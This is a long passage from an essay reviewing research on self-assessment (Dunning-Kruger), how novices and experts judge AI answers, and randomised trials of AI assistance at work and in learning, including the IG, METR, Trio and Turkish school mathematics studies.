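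Another group of critics, Burson, Larrick and Klayman, found in 2006 that the pattern can reverse. On tasks that feel hard, everyone rates themselves low compared with others, so weak performers look accurate and strong ones look badly wrong. Dunning replies that these researchers mostly used trivia questions, where people can tell that they don't know the answer. He adds that weak performers also overestimate their raw scores, which involve no comparison with others.

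A recent study of chess players tried to settle the matter with a better measure of skill. Players have official ratings based on their results, and they know what those ratings mean. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers registered their analysis in advance, and the results may be the strongest evidence yet for the effect. Dunning described the results in an October 2025 talk, printed as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026). On average, players believed that their rating understated their true strength by up to 180 points. That is a substantial error, since a player 180 points stronger than her rating would score about 74% against opponents with that rating.

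I would not rely much on the claim that weak performers are uniquely blind to their own level. The grading result is safer. The objection depends on the same score being used both to sort people into weak and strong groups and to check their self-ratings. The grading study instead compared participants' grading with other people's scores. Luck in the original test would have put some able students in the bottom group and some weaker ones in the top group, which would have narrowed the difference between the two groups' grading.

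### Why the best work is harder to recognise than the worst

In an undated interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning described later experiments on whether people find some levels of performance easier to spot than others. People took a logic test and then estimated the scores of other students, whose papers ranged from terrible to perfect. Almost everyone recognised the student who got about four of 20 questions right, but on average they thought the student with a perfect paper got only 12 or 13. Paying up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. Dunning and his collaborator Jeremy Cone call this the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet whom nobody believed. The interview gives no sample sizes, so the figures are best read as a rough pattern.

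A simple model reproduces it. Suppose that each question has five options, and that a grader marks an answer right if it matches her own. She gets a share *a* of the questions right herself, the other student gets a share *b* right, and their wrong answers fall evenly over the other options. On average she will then mark as right

20 × [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/4]

answers out of 20. If she knows 13 of the answers herself, she gives a perfect paper 13. She gives a paper with four right answers exactly 4. A weaker grader who knows only nine answers gives the perfect paper 9 but also gives the poor paper 4. A paper with four right answers out of 20 is no better than guesswork, so it agrees with every grader equally seldom, however much she knows.

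Real graders are less rigid than this model, since people often know when they are unsure. Still, the model explains why work better than our own can look like a mistake to us, because both differ from what we would have done. A learner who edits an AI's output until it matches her own idea of good work may be removing the parts that were better than she could have done herself.

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that groups relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can go wrong when too few members recognise the best idea. This evidence suggests that a beginner who posts her work online should trust her audience's rejections more than its ranking of the good pieces.

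### How people learn to judge

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together. Kahneman had spent decades documenting bad expert judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while picking stocks fails the first. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

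By this standard, someone who mixes songs at home is in a poor position to learn, because her feedback comes late and mostly from friends. Kruger and Dunning argue that such feedback teaches little, partly because people seldom criticise each other to their faces. Even when they do, a failure can have many causes, and the person who failed can blame one unrelated to skill. In a You Are Not So Smart interview (*Transcript*), Dunning adds that politeness helps bad singers reach television auditions.

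Feedback alone does not make people good judges of themselves, however. The chess players learn the result of every game and still overrate themselves. In a psychology course that Dunning describes, strong students predicted their results more accurately from one test to the next, while weak students stayed too optimistic all term. Weak performers may also be less interested in learning about the skill they lack. When researchers told business students their scores on a test of emotional intelligence and offered them a half-price book on the subject, 64% of the top quarter wanted it, compared with 19% of the bottom quarter.

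The education researcher Royce Sadler gave a different account in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989). Sadler argued that to improve, a learner must understand the standard she is aiming for, compare her own work with it, and then act to close the gap. A teacher's comment helps only a student who already has some idea of what good work looks like. No list of rules captures the standard for complex work such as essays, so students have to learn it by judging real examples with someone who can already judge them well.

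Sadler's paper is an argument about teaching, not an experiment, but it fits several of the findings. Dunning says in the podcast interview that amateurs often think they are near the top because they have never seen top performers, like the best swimmer in a high school who arrives at college and finds herself in the bottom fifth. But seeing better work is not enough. Kruger and Dunning's weak graders saw better papers and did not judge their own performance any more accurately. No one had told them which papers were good or why. The students in the card-puzzle study got an explanation, and their judgement improved within minutes.

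AI can give a learner as many examples as she wants, including some better than anything she could make. Sadler's account suggests that these better examples will help her little unless she also gets an explanation of what makes them good. An explanation from the AI will help only if she can tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one.

### Judging AI answers

Novices make two errors with AI advice. They reject good advice because it conflicts with what they already think, and they accept bad advice because they have no view of their own to compare it with.

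In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions along with advice from an AI system. People who overrated their own performance used the advice too little, and their results suffered. A tutorial that revealed the right answers and explained why a participant's wrong choices were wrong made people's self-assessments much more accurate and helped the overconfident use the advice better. But people who had underrated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial and did worse, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. Overall, the tutorial's benefit to performance was too small to distinguish from chance.

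The second error may be more common, because people tend to believe what they read. In his 2025 talk, Dunning described showing one group a set of science statements and another group the same statements reversed, such as "Fat contains more calories than pure alcohol" and its opposite. Without bias, the shares calling each version true would average 50%, but for most items the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. This fits the previous section's worked example, which assumes that the expert and the novice differ only in how much faulty work they catch. The perfect logic papers suggest that novices also reject more good work when they have answers of their own.

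Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can spot wrong AI answers. They showed 301 people, recruited online, questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

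Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also trusted an answer less when its explanation used uncertain wording. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

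The same gap appeared when people overruled the AI. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted its answer 82% of the time. The answers they rejected were right 39% of the time, compared with about half of the AI's answers overall, so they had some sense of where it was weak. But their own answers were right only 33% of the time, so they would have scored slightly better by accepting everything, as in the worked example of a poor checker.

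These people mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models often got wrong. Models of late 2026 would answer most of those questions correctly, so a user who trusted them blindly would do well. Models have also improved on harder questions. Dunning said that in April 2025 the best chatbots correctly answered 25% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialised knowledge. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The remaining errors are on questions whose answers almost no layperson could check.

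### Judging one's own work with AI

People also have to judge what they have produced with the tool's help. Fernandes and colleagues ran the most direct test of this, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews. In two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, people used ChatGPT to help them solve logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the first, they scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about four points. Weak performers no longer overrated themselves more than strong ones did.

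That error is much larger than the average error in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 logic study, which took its 20 questions from a guide to the same admission test. Students in that study overestimated their scores by less than half a point on average, and the bottom quarter overestimated by 4.6 points. The average person using AI was nearly as far off as those weakest students, who worked without it. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people differ.

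Fernandes and colleagues found that people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own results less accurately. Knowing how a language model works is different from knowing logic, but self-rated expertise in the subject itself can be just as uninformative. In Kruger and Dunning's grammar study, students' ratings of their own grammar had no reliable relation to their scores.

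Koch thinks people lose track of what they understand because they judge themselves by the quality of the output, which the AI raises for everyone. An older finding suggests how this could happen. People cannot directly tell whether they are right, so they rely on clues such as how quickly an answer came to mind. Dunning cites a 1993 experiment in which people who had seen possible answers beforehand responded faster and felt surer, whether or not the answers were correct. An AI removes the struggle that would have shown a learner that the work was beyond her ability. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds this pattern in several recent studies and suggests that novices are especially vulnerable.

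The effect may continue after people stop using the AI. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

### Tests with right answers, and crafts

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with one right answer. Judging an answer to such a question is almost the same as giving one, so the two abilities unsurprisingly go together. In other fields, people can judge work they could not produce. Kruger and Dunning mention basketball coaches who could never dunk, and art appraisers who know they lack the steady hand to make the calligraphy they appraise. Dunning later added the example of free throws, which anyone who can see can judge.

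Dunning cites a 1982 review that correlated people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance. The correlation was 0.47 for athletic skills, 0.33 for technical ones, 0.20 for mechanical ones and 0.04 for management. An athlete can see the ball miss, but a manager rarely gets such a direct test of the outcome.

The joke study is the closest of the four to testing a craft, and it shows how hard crafts are to test. Students rated 30 jokes and were scored on how closely they agreed with professional comedians. Kruger and Dunning never asked them to write jokes, so the study cannot show whether the ability to judge jokes goes with the ability to write them. The comedians did not fully agree with each other, and Kruger and Dunning left out the ratings of one of the eight because they differed so much from the rest. Some of the students' "errors" were probably differences of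 taste, and the same would be true of judging an audio mix, where [trained and untrained listeners](#) may want different things.

Dunning's favourite example of unrecognised genius, *Vertigo*, has the same difficulty. The film got mixed reviews when it came out and topped a British Film Institute poll half a century later. Perhaps the first critics could not see how good it was, but tastes may also have changed.

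A study of first-year nursing students, which Dunning describes in the 2011 chapter, is closer to how people judge practical work. Each student dressed a wound and then watched a video of it with an instructor. On average, the students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors with gloves but only 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. How well they spotted errors varied widely by type of error within a single task, which a single overall score for each person would hide.

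Most of these experiments also lasted a single session. The grammar students came back after several weeks, but only to grade. If judgment does develop before skill, beginners should be better judges of AI output than their own work suggests. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test judging and making in the same people over months of practice.

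## Experiments with AI on tasks outside a person's expertise

In the previous section's experiments, people mostly judged answers. Trials of AI at work measure what people produce with the tool. The most useful trials give the same tool and the same job to people with different backgrounds, so differences between tools cannot be why some of them do better.

### The trial at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI at IG, a British financial trading company that publishes articles about investing on its website. Of the 78 employees who took part, 12 were web analysts, who write these articles for their job. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who understood what the articles were for but had never written one. The other 40 were technology specialists, mostly software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing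 or writing.

In an experiment designed in 2024, all participants outlined an article, choosing its headings, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Randomly selected participants could use IG's own generative AI tools. IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. The average scores below come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

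| Group | People | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, all three groups produced better outlines than the web analysts did without it. The technology specialists gained about a point and the analysts only 0.3. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, told Rand that outlining follows a template, which suits people with technical training. The three groups' scores with AI are so close together that the tool probably accounted for most of the outlines' quality.

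The results for the articles were different. The marketing specialists nearly matched the analysts, while the technology specialists scored about half a point, or 13%, below both. AI hardly changed the technology specialists' scores. Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, whereas Rand gives 3.42 with AI, so it is unclear whether they scored slightly higher with or without it.

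The researchers call this limit the "GenAI wall", but it applies only to quality. Across all participants, writing an article took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it, and outlining took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without it. A developer whose article is just as mediocre with AI still benefits from writing it in a quarter of the time.

The researchers interviewed participants to find out why the technology specialists got stuck. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that these specialists treated the article like technical documentation. (Bojinov worked on the experiment.) The specialists cut marketing language, shortened the text below the length that suits search engines, and deleted calls to action. One data scientist did not understand the catchy openings that the AI suggested and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" The same danger came up with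 the perfect logic papers in the previous section.

But Harvard Business Review also reports that many technology specialists pasted the AI's text into their articles. Bojinov told Charter, a publication about work, that people outside their field are "just performing at the baseline of the model". If that is right, an unedited AI article would have scored about 3.4, and the marketing specialists' judgement added another half a point. If the technology specialists' edits lowered their scores, an unedited article would have scored higher than 3.4, and they should have left the AI's text alone. Scoring a few unedited drafts would show which explanation is right.

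The marketing specialists matter most for the argument about learners. Olga Pirog, who ran IG's data and AI programme, told Harvard Business Review that they knew what good content looked like but had no practice in writing it. If so, their judgement was ahead of their skill, and AI supplied much of the missing skill. Pirog concludes that training should teach people what makes writing good instead of having them write hundreds of drafts. This is a manager's interpretation, since it is hard to separate judgement from writing in a score for the finished article.

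The trial was small. If half of the analysts had AI, about six people set the expert standard in each condition. Developers and marketers may also differ in how much they care about a marketing article, not only in how well they can judge one. The scores also reflect what IG executives like, and other readers might have agreed with the data scientist who cut the buzzwords because he preferred clear and direct articles.

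A much larger trial supports the result for outlines. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product innovation problems. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. Coming up with product ideas resembles IG's outlining task more than its writing task, so this trial provides little evidence on whether there is a wall in carrying out the work.

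### Trials in which novices gained most

The best-known evidence that novices benefit most from AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Many of them got an assistant built on GPT-3, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore.

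The assistant helped agents resolve 15% more problems per hour on average. The weakest fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the strongest fifth's speed did not change significantly and their quality declined slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The company introduced the tool gradually rather than at random, but a pilot that randomly gave it to half of about 50 agents had similar results.

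These novices were new to their job, but they were not working outside it. They also had several ways of finding out whether a suggestion was good without being able to judge it themselves:

- The developers had trained the assistant on past chats labelled with their results, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Much of the evaluation had therefore happened before a novice saw anything.
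- When the assistant had too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion.
- The customer replied within the same conversation. If the advice was to turn off caps lock and the customer could then log in, the advice had worked.
- The company tracked how many problems each agent resolved, managers gave feedback every week, and bonuses made up an estimated 20% to 40% of pay.

So outside judgement and an outcome test covered most of what a learner must do alone, according to the argument. Agents followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, but the fifth who followed the most at the start gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for the fifth who followed the fewest. We would expect this from the worked example of a poor checker when a tool is reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the agents who followed the suggestions closely may have differed in other ways.

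A newer trial suggests that a customer's reaction is weaker evidence of whether the problem was solved than it seems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents who handle refunds, returns and similar problems for Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Alibaba gave a random group of them an assistant it had developed in 2023 from its Qwen language models. Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and got higher ratings from customers, and the weaker agents' ratings improved most. But customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

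The best fifth of Taobao's agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back for further help. Ni and colleagues attribute this to divided attention. These agents handle several chats at once, and when they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Being good at judging suggestions does not help much if reading them interrupts the work.

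In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an online experiment in which people with access to ChatGPT completed professional writing tasks more quickly. Ni and colleagues note that quality also improved, particularly for lower-skilled workers. These writers had no customer replies to show them whether ChatGPT's draft was good. The weaker writers probably gained because the draft was usually better than what they would have written, so accepting it helped whether or not they could tell. Accepting AI drafts would not have helped IG's technology specialists in the same way, since their articles were about as good without AI as with it.

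### Advice for business owners and patients

A business owner who asks an AI for advice gets much slower feedback than a support agent. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI business advice with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, who ran farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4-based assistant questions over WhatsApp, and the other half got business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then asked the entrepreneurs about their revenue and profit for about two and a half months.

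On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have done over 15% better. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they carried out. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the weaker entrepreneurs more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while the stronger ones chose advice that fitted their circumstances.

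The same advice, such as cutting prices by 10%, can help one shop and hurt another. In a hypothetical example, a shop that buys a shirt for 50 shillings and sells it for 100 would see its profit per shirt fall from 50 to 40, and would have to sell a quarter more shirts to earn the same. A shop that buys the shirt for 80 would see its profit fall from 20 to 10, and would have to sell twice as many. That shop's owner may not discover the mistake for weeks, because revenue goes up and down anyway.

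This is the strongest field evidence that weak judgement limits how much people gain from AI. It goes further than that argument, since the weaker entrepreneurs would have been better off without the tool. However, the randomised result deserves more trust than the explanation. The February 2024 version of the paper attributed the losses to weaker entrepreneurs asking about harder problems, but the published version no longer does. A business may also struggle for reasons other than its owner's poor judgement, such as a bad location or too little cash to survive a price cut that a richer competitor could absorb.

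*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers. Some participants talked to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

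Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

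The AI mentioned a relevant condition in between 66% and 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% when it was given the full description. People often left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

People then lost at least as much again when they chose among the AI's suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, little better than if they had picked from the AI's list at random. This is the result to expect from the argument about evaluation. The first loss is a different problem, because an AI's answer is limited by what the person tells it, and someone who doesn't know medicine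 may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

Expertise alone may not fix this. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In Bean and colleagues' own experiment, participants acted out someone else's illness. A person with a real headache can answer follow-up questions from experience, though fear may make it harder to think clearly.

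In manual work, someone who knows what to do may still be unable to do it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, some of whom had help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of basic tasks.

Beginners sometimes benefit from AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. The language model raised average performance, though some people benefited much more than others.

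### Experts in code they knew well

A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, contradicts the idea that experts gain the most from AI on familiar material, as they should if only the ability to evaluate its output mattered. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Anyone can read and improve the code of such projects, and these averaged over a million lines.

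The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, their tasks took 19% longer with AI. Judging whether a tool is helping is a different skill from judging code, and these experts did it badly even though they were good judges of code.

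The programmers did evaluate the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most said they had made major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues think five things probably slowed the programmers down, though they call this part of their analysis speculative. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help. They already knew the code so well that AI could add little, and it slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it didn't know the unwritten habits of each project.

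Like the expert in the earlier worked example, METR's programmers would have done better without AI, but they did not know it.

An earlier experiment with the coding tool GitHub Copilot had a much better result. Developers built a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished in less than half the time, with the less skilled developers gaining most. Becker and colleagues point out that the developers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass. A novice can use such tests to check the work without an expert's judgment. The task was also small, new and similar to many examples that the AI had probably been trained on. In METR's trial, by contrast, AI agents working alone could often get the main function of a task right but left out documentation or tests, omissions that a beginner would not notice.

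METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, did not find the same slowdown. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and newer tools that can carry out whole tasks by themselves. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

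METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI no longer wanted to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, people estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the programmers' estimates were in the first trial, reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any group. Experts probably now gain from AI in code they know well, but we don't have a good estimate of how much.

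### Distance, feedback and model date

The trials differ in at least three ways that could explain their results: how far the work was from people's own field, how quickly they could see whether it had succeeded, and how good the AI was.

| Trial | AI tool | People and work | Quick sign of success | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3, 2020–21 | Support agents, own job | Customer's reply | 15% more problems resolved per hour, 36% for the weakest |
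| Ni and colleagues | Qwen models, from 2023 | Support agents, own job | Customer's reply | Faster and better rated, but as many repeat contacts |
| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Entrepreneurs, own business | None for weeks | Weak nearly 10% worse, strong perhaps 15% better |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | IG's own tools, 2024 | Developers and data scientists writing marketing articles | None | Faster but no better |
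| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Members of the public, medical decisions | None | No better at choosing what to do, worse at naming conditions |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Expert programmers, own projects | Tests and code review | 19% slower |

The IG study gives the best evidence on how AI's benefit changes with a task's distance from a person's expertise, because its three groups had the same tools at the same time. Distance explains less in other studies. The Kenyan entrepreneurs and METR's programmers were all working in their own field, and many of them did worse with AI. Distance can also increase the benefit, as it did for the novice in the worked example. IG's marketing specialists may have done so well because they knew enough to judge an article but still needed help writing one.

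Feedback seems to matter at least as much. The weakest support agents and the weakest Kenyan entrepreneurs were both struggling at their own job, and both could ignore the AI, but the agents improved by 36% while the entrepreneurs got nearly 10% worse. An agent's customer answers within minutes, while an entrepreneur waits weeks to see whether a price cut has worked. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the support assistant had learned from thousands of similar chats with known outcomes, and GPT-4 had no such record of Kenyan shops. Feedback also doesn't guarantee a gain. METR's programmers had automatic tests and code review by colleagues, but these only showed them that something was wrong, and they still had to fix it.

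A model's age explains little across different trials. The oldest model in the table gave one of the largest gains because its makers had tailored it to one kind of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 2023 trial in which GPT-4 improved consultants' work on some tasks but harmed it on tasks beyond the model's abilities. When the people and the work stay roughly the same, though, newer tools do seem to help, as in METR's two trials.

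None of these trials used the models of late 2026. A developer at IG would probably start from a better draft today, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. In the medical trial, more medical knowledge would have helped very little, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to ask the questions a doctor asks and make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

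## Experiments that test people afterwards without AI

Participants in IG's trial wrote articles in a quarter of the usual time with AI, but the trial did not test whether they could write one alone afterwards. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment with 573 consultants that included a later test without AI. A random group got ChatGPT, with training in how to use it, for data science tasks outside their expertise. These consultants scored higher than the others on three tasks, though not as high as professional data scientists. Afterwards, the experiment found no evidence that they were any better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

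Four other trials give more evidence about when people learn from working with AI. They involved programmers, schoolchildren, law students and patent lawyers, and their results conflict.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that lets a program do other work while it waits. All the participants wrote Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio.

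Each participant read a short explanation of Trio and then had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One printed a timer every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer to either task if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, asked people to explain concepts, say what a piece of code did, or find the error in it.

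The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points or 0.74 standard deviations. If AI had made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in a hundred trials. (A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the second group in its text and about 65% in its chart. The lower figure fits the 4.15 points.)

The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone with AI finished, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task. The small time difference depends on how Shen and Tamkin designed the tasks. In a pilot with 20 people, AI saved much more time because people without it got stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints about those details, which removed some of the work that AI does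 best.

The gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions, where people had to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI had made more errors while working. The median person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one for the median person with AI. People could learn ideas that were on the quiz by fixing some of these errors. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write "await" before calling a function that may need to wait. If she forgets, Python warns her that the function never ran, and to fix it she has to work out how Trio runs things. Someone who pasted in correct code never saw the warning.

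Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown by type of question in advance, so it is less reliable than the overall result. If it holds up, it matters a good deal here, because finding errors in someone else's code is a form of evaluation. The programmers who had help from AI learned least about finding errors, which is the skill they would need to check the AI's work.

They seem to have had some idea of this. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. People who used ChatGPT on law school admission questions, by contrast, greatly overestimated their scores. But the programmers had little reason to act on their doubts, since they were getting a flat $150 and had been told to finish as fast as they could.

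### How the programmers used the AI

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
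| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. So half of the AI users seem to have learned no less than people without AI. Those who asked only about concepts clearly used AI as a complement. They made many errors and fixed them on their own, but were still faster than most of the others.

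The people who asked the AI to fix and check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. This is surprising, because having a tool check one's work sounds like complement use. They asked many questions, but wanted the problem solved rather than explained. Checking is also practice, which a learner loses by handing it to the AI, even if she wrote the first version herself.

These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI. A curious or able programmer may ask more about concepts and also do better on any quiz. Comparing the twelve best AI users with everyone in the other group also makes AI look better than it should, because it leaves out the weaker scorers from the AI group but not from the other. Anthropic says this part of the study does not show that how people used AI caused their scores.

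### Objections to the programming trial

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, points out that about half of the AI users spent their time retyping code the AI had written. When he leaves them out, the remaining AI users are 25% faster. The retypers learned no more than those who pasted the code. Goedecke is right that the trial is poor evidence against a speed-up, but his figure is also unreliable, because excluding people for what they did after random assignment means the two groups are no longer comparable.

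He also asks why Anthropic, which has much better models, funded a study that used GPT-4o. The model's age probably matters less to the quiz result than it seems to. GPT-4o could do both tasks perfectly, so a newer model could not have given better code, though it might have explained the code better. Newer tools write directly into the programmer's files, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they don't have to type a question.

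Goedecke's best objection is that people who work faster get more chances to learn. If a programmer learns 75% as much from each task with AI as she would by hand, she breaks even by doing a third more tasks in the same time. In the trial, the AI group scored about 77% of what the other group scored, but their speed would have let them do only 9% more tasks, so on these figures they learned less per hour. With a tool that halved the time, they would have learned more per hour, provided that later tasks taught as much as the first. Goedecke suspects that nothing replaces working slowly through the code.

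Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for seven years or more. They were new to Trio but not to judging code. Those without AI scored higher than those with it at every level of experience.

The quiz also came straight after the task. In the older experiments on practice, people who had struggled more tended to do better on tests given after a delay. The gap between the groups might therefore have grown with time, but a programmer who used Trio every week would probably have closed it.

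### Two chatbots for school mathematics

The programmers chose how to use the AI, so their trial cannot show the effect of each way of using it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned different kinds of AI to different groups of students.

The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes. Others also had one of two chatbots, both built on GPT-4:

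- The plain chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give the answer if asked.
- The tutor had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. For each problem, its instructions also included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practiced without AI.

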